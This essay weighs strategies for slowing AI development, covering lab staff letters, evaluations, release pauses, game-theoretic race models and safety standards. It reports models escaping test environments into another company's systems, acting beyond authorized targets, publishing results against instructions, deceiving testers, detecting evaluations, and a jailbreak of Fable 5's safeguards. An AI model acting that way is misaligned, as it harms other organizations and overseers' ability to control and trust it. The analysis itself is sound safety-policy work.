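Employees can overturn a lab's decision when nearly all of them want to. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned, and Altman returned within days. The employees had this power because the company was worth little without them, but they used it to bring Altman back, not to slow AI development.

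Employees worried about safety were in a much weaker position. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, published a letter asking for the freedom to warn the public about risks, The Hill reported. They wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns.

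By July 2026 such concern was much more respectable. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports on an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier," signed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, among others. The signatories wrote that society might need "the option to buy time," almost the same words as the 2022 proposal. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

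Andrew Trask compared the signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn, and Zvi Mowshowitz published the figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are far below the nine in ten who forced Altman's return. However, senior researchers signed at a higher rate than other staff, and many people who agreed may not have signed. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, but this was a small victory for the staff because their employers had little to give up. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

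The pauses that summer are the best candidate for a real change of course. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training partly because staff were concerned. But both companies were also investigating incidents in which their models had broken out of test environments and into other organizations' computers. Altman said one of these incidents, a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, had forced OpenAI to pause training. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) describes a narrower step, in which both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards.

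OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in a week before the letter came out, so the break-in probably did more than the letter to cause OpenAI's pause. Staff pressure may have made the pause longer or more thorough. But a pause at one company doesn't necessarily delay AGI, and on 28 August, a month after the letter, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

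In October OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Kelvin Chan (2026) of the Associated Press reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the two sides disagree about the reason. OpenAI said it dismissed them for a breach of trust. It said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

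Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, the evaluation group it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and gave him no further details. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI possible to monitor. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The three also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety.

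Outsiders can't settle this, since OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled. The case still matters for Shah's advice to work from inside the labs. A safety team knows things that no outsider does and can talk to decision-makers every day, but the company decides what the team may share and whether its members keep their jobs. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, other employees who work with outside evaluators now have a reason to be more cautious. Coordination between labs, which Shah thought insiders could do best, requires employees to talk to people outside their own company.

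### What if the labs already care?

Sending alignment researchers to persuade the people building AI seems pointless if those people already take the danger seriously. This objection had some force even in 2022. In an AI Impacts survey that year, as Nolan recalls, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. The objection is much stronger for the labs in 2026.

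In September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Two senior colleagues still at Anthropic publicly backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

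Concern among a lab's staff is not enough to slow it down. Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and Coxon described Anthropic's staff as understanding the risks well but believing they had to develop the technology first. Anthropic had also dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control its models' risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). The 2022 proposal assumed that a lab would slow down if its people were worried and had practical measures available. Many people at Anthropic were very worried, including the chief executive, but the company kept training more powerful models.

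Some persuasion is still worth attempting, because labs and individuals differ. Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. But just before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice president of research, wrote of wondering for the first time whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Someone in that position makes the decisions Wentworth had in mind, and a good conversation with them when they are having doubts might achieve more than many conversations with junior engineers.

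Executives at both companies also argued that safety and capability don't really conflict, because more powerful models seem to follow their users' intentions better most of the time. This argument is close to the question about InstructGPT that some people in Shah's test could not answer well. An alignment researcher who can answer it well can tell a lab's leaders something useful. But an executive who already accepts the answer and still expects a rival to build the same system needs some assurance about the rival, which someone who talks to only one company can't provide.

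## Do demonstrations of danger make developers hold back?

A company that has already heard the arguments about AI risk may still react when one of its own models misbehaves. The 2022 proposal described two ways such evidence could buy time. Researchers at a lab might see a clear failure in an existing model, conclude that alignment is harder than they thought, and become more cautious in general. Or an evaluation might reveal a problem with a particular model, leading the lab to postpone its release, as the imaginary lab Magma does. *Ways to buy time* also mentions an extreme case, in which a compelling demonstration convinces a lab not to deploy a system that could destroy the world. Such a demonstration would add end time, when a delay may be worth most.

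A demonstration on a toy system can persuade people if they believe a powerful system could fail in the same way. An evaluation works only if it is right about the model being tested and somebody with authority acts on the result.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The proposal's example of an agent that learned to go right instead of getting a coin comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The agent played CoinRun, a game in which the coin earns 10 points and nothing else earns any. Each level has a new layout of enemies and obstacles, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing moves. When the researchers moved the coin from its usual place at the far right, the agent still ran and jumped competently to the end of the level.

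Goal misgeneralization differs from an ordinary malfunction because the agent remains competent. In a new environment, it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward from the one it was trained on, so it earns little of the training reward. In CoinRun, the agent is trained to reach a coin but appears to pursue moving right, which always led to the coin during training.

The formal definition of goal misgeneralization compares two explanations of the agent's path through a level. Let p_agt be the probability of that path if something with a goal produced it, and p_dev the probability if a mechanism without a goal did. Goal misgeneralization requires a low R and, on average, p_agt > p_dev. An agent that walks into a wall and stays there also earns a low R, but a goal explains its path no better than a mechanism without one.

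The same thing happened in other games. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of the trials that counted. Another agent earned points only for opening chests and trained in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it collected them all before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

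A skeptical engineer would argue that the CoinRun failure is no reason to slow down, because more varied training data easily fixes it. When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

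But that fix depends on knowing what to vary. The experimenters had chosen the coin's position, so they knew it was the misleading feature. The designers of an AGI would face a huge number of accidental patterns in its training, and might not learn which one mattered until the system was in a situation they had never tested. The demonstration is good evidence that training on the right reward doesn't guarantee the right goal, but it gives little evidence of how often this will happen in more capable systems or how hard it will be to prevent.

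It's also easy to retell misleadingly, because someone who hears that the agent "ignores the coin" might expect it to almost never get the coin. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels and found that it got the coin in 59% of the levels where the coin had moved. A baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The coin is often on the way to the end of the level, so an agent that only runs right will pick it up more than half the time.

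Shah objected to the 2022 proposal because of this kind of distortion. He expected that if many people set out to produce demonstrations, the results would show failures unlike the ones he feared, and the most viral demonstration, rather than the most accurate, would dominate the discussion. He thought that producing them on a wide scale would probably do net harm. He had just helped to write one of the proposal's other examples, so he was clearly objecting to producing demonstrations in bulk for their effect on an audience, not to the research itself.

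### Which evidence changed a developer's plans?

Machine learning researchers often ask for empirical evidence, but no one has measured well whether the CoinRun experiment made anyone at a lab more cautious. OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are better evidence, because the company explained what had prompted them.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on a problem by itself for very long periods. After testing the model, the company gave some of its staff access. The model then took unauthorized actions of a kind the tests had missed. In one case, it published a result on a public website despite instructions to post results only on an internal channel. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model further, and added a monitor that could interrupt its work.

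The company then replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access several weeks before it published the account in July. In this case, persuasive evidence changed a company's behavior much as the 2022 authors hoped, but it delayed the internal use of one model, and there is no sign that it slowed the company's other research.

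The break-in at Hugging Face had a larger effect. In August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: the break-in and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It also put its largest planned run on hold while it trained smaller models and looked for more evidence of alignment. The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it covered.

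This was a pause in training, which matters more for the date of AGI than a postponed release, but OpenAI began training a more powerful model only ten days after the announcement. Unlike CoinRun, the evidence behind the pause came from a real incident, in which a model broke into another company's systems and OpenAI had to answer for it. An outside researcher who stages a failure in a laboratory can't put the same pressure on a company.

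OpenAI later turned the incident into a controlled test. It gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the targets they were allowed to work on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. A lab researcher who believed that models just do what users want would have had trouble explaining the 48%. But OpenAI had already changed its plans by the time it published these figures in the announcement of Astra's release, where they served to reassure customers about the new model.

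Even the open letter that lab employees signed in July gave a forecast about capabilities as its reason, rather than a demonstration of danger. Its opening, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted, says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that nobody can easily predict how much this would speed up progress. The signatories may also have had recent incidents in mind.

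### From Barnes's project to release decisions

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Beth Barnes's evaluations team at ARC tested whether the model could copy itself to other computers and gather resources without help. It could not, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. The team left ARC later that year and became METR, an independent nonprofit.

METR can report its findings to a developer, but it can't stop a release. Neither could Apollo Research in 2025, when it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised the company not to deploy it. That version had deceived people at a high rate in tests where deception was useful. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version in May. This is very close to the Magma story, although it's hard to say whether the advice delayed the release or only changed what Anthropic released.

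Test results and demonstrations affected several more releases in 2026.

| Model | Main evidence | Danger | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Large increase in hacking ability | Misuse | Anthropic | No general release |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | A way around Fable 5's safeguards | Misuse | US government | Withdrawn for 19 days |
| GPT-5.6, June | Hacking ability similar to Mythos | Misuse | OpenAI, at the government's request | Partners only for about two weeks |
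| GPT-6 Astra, August | Possible critical hacking ability | Misuse, and accidents in testing | OpenAI | Slower development, release in September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Problems in internal alignment tests | Misalignment | OpenAI | October release dropped |

In most of these cases the worry was about what people would do with the model. Anthropic said it limited Mythos Preview to partners working on cyber defense because of the model's large increase in capabilities. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* also connects the decision to concerns about cybersecurity. A perfectly obedient model would have raised the same concern, since it would obey criminals too.

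The June withdrawal did begin with a demonstration. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon researchers had found prompts that made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities, despite safeguards meant to block such requests. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The government learned of the report and, on 12 June, barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, three days after their release.

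Anthropic thought the evidence was far too weak to justify suspending access to Fable 5. When it repeated the Amazon researchers' work, every other model it tried could produce the same exploit, including its small Haiku 4.5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic warned that the same standard would essentially halt all new releases by the leading developers. It had an obvious commercial interest in saying so. Still, the government did not require a different model. It lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases.

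If Anthropic's comparison is right, the case supports Shah's warning. A demonstration that revealed almost nothing new about Fable 5 led to two models being taken off the market, while much more worrying evidence about model behavior had no comparable effect on government policy. The delay bought little time for alignment research, because it interrupted sales and access to a finished model and gave Anthropic a reason to work on filters. This weakens a reply that a supporter of the 2022 proposal could make, that a delay is useful whatever causes it.

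OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that GPT-5.6 fell short of the company's threshold for critical hacking ability. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some components of an attack, but did not assemble a working attack by itself. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices nevertheless asked for a limited release. A source told Axios that they did so because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

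People disagree about how voluntary this was. A White House official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies." Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes a de facto licensing system based on a framework the administration had not made public. OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials before the government acted against Anthropic, but afterward it had good reason to think that refusing a request could set it back by more than two weeks.

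The Astra decision in August followed a written rule. OpenAI's safety framework defines a critical level of hacking ability as being able to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Astra did well enough in early tests that the company could not rule out this level of ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework then required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. Uncertainty was enough to trigger the rule, so nobody had to prove that the danger was real.

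Astra came out less than four weeks later, in early September. The delay was partly about misalignment, since a model that hacks well is more dangerous if it acts without permission. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities were outpacing safety and alignment.

The clearest case of misalignment stopping a release is GPT-6.1 Astra. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI abandoned an October launch after internal tests found problems with alignment and with how the model handled tasks without authorization. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, describes the likely result as a delay. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its customers waited perhaps a month longer for a new model,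 though it's unclear whether its research was delayed at all.

### Could a dangerous model pass?

When John Wentworth warned that staff would game a lab's safety tests, Larsen agreed that the problem would get worse if several labs relied on the same tests. He thought tests of a model's abilities would be harder to game than tests of its behavior, although developers would face the same pressure to pass them.

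A developer can train a model to behave well in situations that resemble a test, and may do so without meaning to cheat. It's harder to make a skilled model look unskilled without giving up skills that customers want. This may be one reason ability tests decided more releases in 2026 than behavior tests did, though hacking ability is also easier to measure and for a government to understand.

Astra's score of 0% is hard to interpret. OpenAI built the test after the Hugging Face incident and was working to reduce the same kind of misbehavior while it trained Astra. The model may have learned to respect limits in general, or only in tasks like those in the test. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model favors the first explanation, because improvements on tests built from real incidents also led to safer behavior in use. But within a month of Astra's release, internal tests had found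 authorization problems in GPT-6.1 Astra, so a good score for one version is weak evidence about the next.

Models can also notice that they are being tested. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. It is hard to check whether this suspicion made the model behave better. The natural method is to compare the cases where the model suspected a test with those where it did not, but a thousand cases would include only 40 without suspicion. A type of misbehavior that occurs once in a hundred cases would probably not appear among those 40.

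A model's ability to notice that a situation looks artificial weakens demonstrations of danger as well as reassuring results. If the model notes the artificiality and then misbehaves, a skeptic can say that it was playing along with a fiction. Persuading a lab therefore requires realistic conditions, which usually means access to the lab's own systems.

Developers have started to respond. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on models that reason about how they are being tested or only pretend to be aligned, and on attempts to forecast misbehavior by simulating how the company's own staff use Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI also concluded from the long-running model that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior, so companies need limited deployment and the ability to pause. That is sensible, but it changes the 2022 plan, in which Magma learns about the danger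 before anyone uses its model. OpenAI learned about it from a model that was already in use.

### How much research does this work give up?

The CoinRun experiment was alignment research. It identified a way in which training can fail, explained some of the conditions for it, and gave other researchers something to work on. *CoinRun*, for example, used the game to test a remedy called ACE, in which an agent keeps learning in the levels with moved coins but receives no information about its reward there. In one situation where the standard agent stayed stuck, the ACE agent went back for the coin. Someone who leaves another alignment project to produce work like this is still doing alignment research, so little or no delay is needed to justify the move.

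A test of hacking ability, by contrast, measures what a model could do for an attacker and provides little evidence about which goals it has learned. The people best qualified to run it may be security experts who would never have worked on alignment. An alignment researcher who moves to this work gives up more than one who moves to testing alignment, even though hacking tests influenced releases more in 2026.

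With about 750 technical researchers in 2026, the break-even delay is about 12 hours for each person-year of lost research. The three organizations that specialize in evaluations had about 100 technical staff in 2025. If none of their work counted as alignment research, and all of them would otherwise have done it, they would need to delay AGI by about 49 days for each year they worked. If half of their work counted, they would need to delay it by about 24 days. OpenAI's two-week training pause would fall short of both figures, even if it delayed AGI by the full two weeks and the evaluators deserved all the credit.

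Outside researchers deserve only part of the credit. The company's own staff ran the tests that slowed Astra and stopped GPT-6.1, on models that outsiders could not yet buy. This supports Shah's advice to do such work from inside a lab. Independent researchers still have an advantage in designing tests that a company wouldn't think of or wouldn't want to publish. For an alignment researcher, this work is usually close to the research they already do.

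## Can competing developers be brought to slow down?

A worrying test result can persuade one company to hold back a model while its competitors carry on. Three months before the proposal to buy time, the blogger Scott Alexander's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* (2022) surveyed the reasons why people who feared AI did so little to slow it down. Alexander compared AI safety to an imaginary world in which oil companies and environmental activists belong to one friendly community and go to the same parties. People worried about AI had helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and DeepMind and OpenAI employed two of the biggest safety teams.

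Alexander mainly objected that a campaign to shame AI companies would mostly affect those that could be shamed. In his made-up example, OpenAI builds superintelligence in 2040. If it slows down, Facebook builds it in 2044, and if American companies all slow down, China builds it in 2048. Alexander expected OpenAI to try whatever safety methods existed by then, even expensive ones, whereas Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had called warnings of extinction irresponsible.

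Suppose OpenAI would use a solution to alignment 80% of the time and Facebook 40% of the time. Facebook's later date is better only if the extra years more than double the chance that a solution exists. Four extra years might not be enough, but thirty might, and Alexander admitted that the real dates could be 2030 and 2060. Larsen and colleagues would accept a lower chance that the eventual builder used a solution, because they thought most of the danger came from having no solution at all. Larsen considered this problem the strongest argument against buying time.

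Alexander also feared losing the companies' goodwill. The companies paid for safety teams and gave them access to the latest models. The field also recruited from AI researchers, who might come to see safety advocates as Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Grace answered that many AI researchers also consider the danger serious, so asking for caution hardly betrays them. People outside the safety community, who have no such alliance to lose, can ask for it too. The fear looks exaggerated in hindsight, since more than a thousand lab employees signed the 2026 letter asking for a way to slow down.

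Grace's strongest complaint was that people who would happily spend decades trying to make a superintelligence safe dismissed as hopeless any attempt to persuade others not to build a dangerous one. Alexander had partly conceded this. He thought an agreement with China sounded really hard, but when AI policy people asked whether it was harder than alignment, he accepted their point. Grace's complaint is a good reason to think seriously about slowing AI down, but it doesn't show that slowing down is feasible, or that alignment researchers are the right people to attempt it.

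### Two precedents for restraint

Grace listed valuable technologies that people had held back out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear power, fracking, geoengineering and human cloning. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace also argued that people can coordinate without a world government. They don't need a treaty against eating sand, for example, because hardly anyone wants to eat it. Social disapproval can discourage other behavior, and countries with similar interests may separately pass similar laws.

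The closest precedent for the 2022 proposal is the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, which combine genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists, concerned about hazards in their own field, asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments. They met at Asilomar in California the following February and replaced the moratorium with shared safety rules, which were stricter for more dangerous experiments and allowed work to resume.

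But the seven-month Asilomar pause did the biologists little harm. Most of them worked at universities and depended on public funders who could enforce the rules, and the field had hardly any industry yet. A biologist who waited might lose credit for a discovery, while an AI company that waits can lose customers and investors. Biologists could also tell from an experiment's plan whether the pause covered it, whereas a dangerous AI training run may look like any other until somebody tests the model. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that experts can agree to a short pause in specific experiments, but weak evidence that companies would agree to slow their main business for years.

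Human gene editing is a better test of whether China would go ahead with something other countries had stopped. Grace notes that countries barely pursue it, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. When a scientist in China edited the genes of babies, China imprisoned him.

Countries had little temptation to edit embryos, however, because they would have to wait about twenty years for the children to grow up, while AI already makes money and helps armies. It's also easier to stop something new than something the economy depends on, so the precedent fits superintelligence better than existing chatbots. No business yet relies on superintelligence, so a government could forbid it without taking away a product people use.

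### When is it safe to wait?

Grace also questioned whether developers are in an arms race. In her simplest model, two developers each have ten units of wealth and decide whether to build advanced AI or wait. Building costs one unit. If only one of them builds, it takes the other's ten units, and if both build, neither takes anything. Grace then added a chance that AI destroys everything if anyone builds it, in which case each developer loses ten units.

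Call this chance q. A developer that builds while its rival waits can expect

10(1 − q) − 10q − 1 = 9 − 20q.

If both developers wait, each gets zero. Neither gains by breaking this mutual restraint when 9 − 20q is below zero, which requires q to be above 45%.

If the rival builds, a developer that waits loses its ten units whether or not the AI is safe. If the developer builds too, its expected payoff is −10q − 1, which is better if q is below 90%.

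| Chance of destruction | Both wait | Build while rival waits | Wait while rival builds | Both build | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 7 | −10 | −2 | Build |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 | Do what the rival does |
| 95% | 0 | −10 | −10 | −10.5 | Wait |

At 10%, both developers build and end up worse off than if both had waited. At 95%, neither builds, even if they distrust each other. At 50%, the value Grace chose, the outcome depends on trust. Waiting is one unit better than building if the rival waits but four units worse if the rival builds, so a developer should wait only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will.

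It is hard to get several competing developers to slow down. A developer that is 95% sure each of five rivals will wait, and treats their decisions as independent, is only 77% sure that all five will.

Many people at the labs put the danger well below 45%. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put it above 10%, and at 10% building is the better choice in the model. But in the model, extinction is no worse than losing to a competitor, and Grace acknowledged that she had made up the numbers. If extinction is a loss of 100 units instead of ten, mutual restraint becomes stable at a danger of about 8%, which is below Hubinger's estimate.

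Treating extinction as a greater loss doesn't remove the need for trust, though. If the rival builds, both developers face the same risk of extinction, and the one that waited also loses its wealth if they survive. Building therefore remains the better reply until q reaches 90%. With extinction at 100 units and a 10% danger, a developer again has to be more than 80% sure that its rival will wait. Both must also believe in the danger. If one developer puts it at 1%, that developer builds, which gives the worried one a reason to build too.

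Outreach that convinces every lab of the danger can make an agreement to slow down stable, but each lab also needs evidence that the others will keep to it. A promise is poor evidence, because even a lab that plans to build is better off if its rivals wait, so it has a reason to promise too.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower development, and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea within nine hours (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). These statements came close to testing Grace's guess that convincing the ten most relevant lab leaders would produce a decent slowdown. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, their statements were an attempt to shape regulation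 in their favor or an election stunt.

Sacks was right that a voluntary slowdown would be more convincing than a statement. Altman did take a more costly step when he delayed OpenAI's public offering beyond 2026, citing safety work as one reason. Anthropic kept preparing its own offering. Karpf (2026) adds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A company in the lead has a commercial reason to want everyone to slow down together, so its support is weaker evidence of concern than support from a company that is behind. OpenAI released another leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later.

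Grace's simple model makes waiting look worse than it may be, because in it a second developer adds no danger and waiting does nothing to make AI safer. In a more detailed model, developers divide their effort between capabilities and safety, and half of one developer's safety work also helps its rival. In one example, the rival ignores safety and unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom. The other developer should still put all its effort into safety, although this reduces its chance of building AGI first from 50% to zero. It does more good by making the rival's AI half as safe as possible than by winning with an unsafe system.

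Grace did not trust any of these models very far, and used them mainly to show that racing is not obviously right. The detailed model also supports technical research, because a safety method that competitors will copy reduces the danger even without an agreement between them.

### How far ahead are the leading labs?

A careful lab that can't rely on an agreement can still slow down until its rivals catch up. Larsen and colleagues guessed in 2022 that the leading labs were more than six months ahead of less careful competitors. They said this guess was fairly sensitive to timelines, and that a few very large projects would probably lead if scale was critical.

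By late 2026 the gap was smaller on general tests. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published in December, Sebastian Raschka estimated how long it takes models that anyone can download to match the best ones companies offer to the public. He put the leading downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. In October Epoch AI had put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months.

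These figures may understate the lead, because the top labs have stronger unreleased models. It's also easier to match an existing model than to build the next one, so a company three months behind might fall further back if the leaders stopped releasing models to learn from. And the developers of downloadable models aren't necessarily careless. The comparison is still the best available test of the guess, and it suggests that six months was too optimistic for general ability in 2026, but about right for hacking.

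A three-month lead doesn't make up for much lost research. Suppose 90 of the roughly 750 technical researchers in 2026 had left to buy time, and the other 660 had gained three extra months. Those 660 would have done 165 more person-years of research, less than the 180 that the 90 would have done in two years. The delay would be worth more if it came just before AGI, but a lab can use its lead only once.

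Amodei reached a similar conclusion about countries. As Berkowitz reports, he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones, because if they slowed further, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would move ahead.

### Publishing less

The 2022 proposal listed several ways for labs to slow down without relying on one company's lead. Publishing less is the easiest for a lab, since it also keeps the lab's discoveries from competitors. Larsen and colleagues cited PaLM, a Google language model that trained 15% faster because of a published trick for running parts of the network in parallel. Without the trick, a 60-day training run would have taken about 69 days. In *Ways to buy time*, they praised Anthropic for promising not to publish capabilities research beyond the state of the art, and hoped that others would do the same.

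Researchers lose more than their employers do when their work is withheld, because they build careers on publications. Grace describes how the physicist Leo Szilárd and his colleagues dealt with this in the 1940s, when they wanted to keep nuclear research from helping Germany. Scientists sent papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but asked the journals to delay publication. Szilárd also suggested giving the scientists funding to make up for the delayed credit.

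The leading labs did become more secretive, but competition alone could explain that. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training method, citing both competition and safety. Secrecy has also bought little time. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without explaining how to reproduce it. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model of similar ability and its method. The three-month gap in 2026 also suggests that competitors find most of the same improvements quickly, or work them out from the finished products.

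### Shared safety standards

A lab that tests its models for two months before release loses customers to one that doesn't. Requiring both to run the tests removes that disadvantage. Standards can also spread to new companies. Larsen and colleagues hoped that talented researchers would refuse to work for a developer that avoided outside audits, which would give even a careless company a reason to be audited.

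Mau, who had criticized the proposal for neglecting government, thought standards could help before anyone knew how to make AI reliably safe. Standards could specify which training runs not to start and when to stop one already under way. Such rules would buy time directly, whereas a requirement to publish a safety plan may not delay anything.

The standards that governments and companies had agreed on by the end of 2026 were mostly about testing and disclosure.

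| Arrangement | Who takes part | Main requirements | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large AI developers | Published safety plans, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Yes |
| White House commitments, September 2026 | Six US companies | Internal controls and independent audits | No |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate," shared alerts about serious incidents | No |
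| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours | Yes |

The White House commitments came closest to including all the leading American developers. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan under which the industry continues to regulate itself. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a step toward a standard for self-regulation but thinks other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

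Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not sign the Paris Call. The Next Web reported that the call set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The state laws are enforceable, with fines of up to $1 million in New York for a first violation, but a company can comply with them and keep training at full speed. Competitors have agreed to reveal more about what they are doing, which a later agreement on pace would need, but none of these arrangements limits pace.

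### Helping a rival finish

OpenAI's 2018 charter makes a more ambitious promise to stop competing with a rival that is close to AGI and assist it instead. The promise applies only if the rival shares OpenAI's values and cares about safety. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

This promise reduces how much a developer loses when its rival builds first, a part of Grace's game that fear of extinction leaves unchanged. Suppose the winner takes only one of the loser's ten units, and there is a 10% danger of extinction, in which a developer would lose all ten. A developer that waits while its rival builds then expects to lose 1.9 units, compared with two if it joins the race. If the rival waits, the developer expects to lose 1.1 units by building alone and nothing by waiting. Waiting is therefore better whatever the rival does, even though the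 danger is far below 45%.

The charter describes OpenAI's side of such an arrangement, but it doesn't promise OpenAI a share of the winner's success, which is what would make stopping attractive. It also leaves OpenAI to judge whether the other project is careful enough and close enough to AGI. In 2026 Anthropic was ahead, according to Karpf, and many people at the labs expected AGI soon, but OpenAI was still competing with it in November. *Ways to buy time* expressed the hope that more labs would adopt similar promises. A binding version would need an agreed test for when the promise applies and a contract that divides the gains. Because the contract would be between competitors, it could raise antitrust problems.

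### Meetings between labs

Joint events can make a company more confident that a competitor will wait, though they can't change what it earns by racing. Larsen and colleagues thought much of the race came from companies' fears that a competitor would use AGI badly or build an unaligned system. Leaders have less reason to hurry if they know each other and can see that both companies take precautions.

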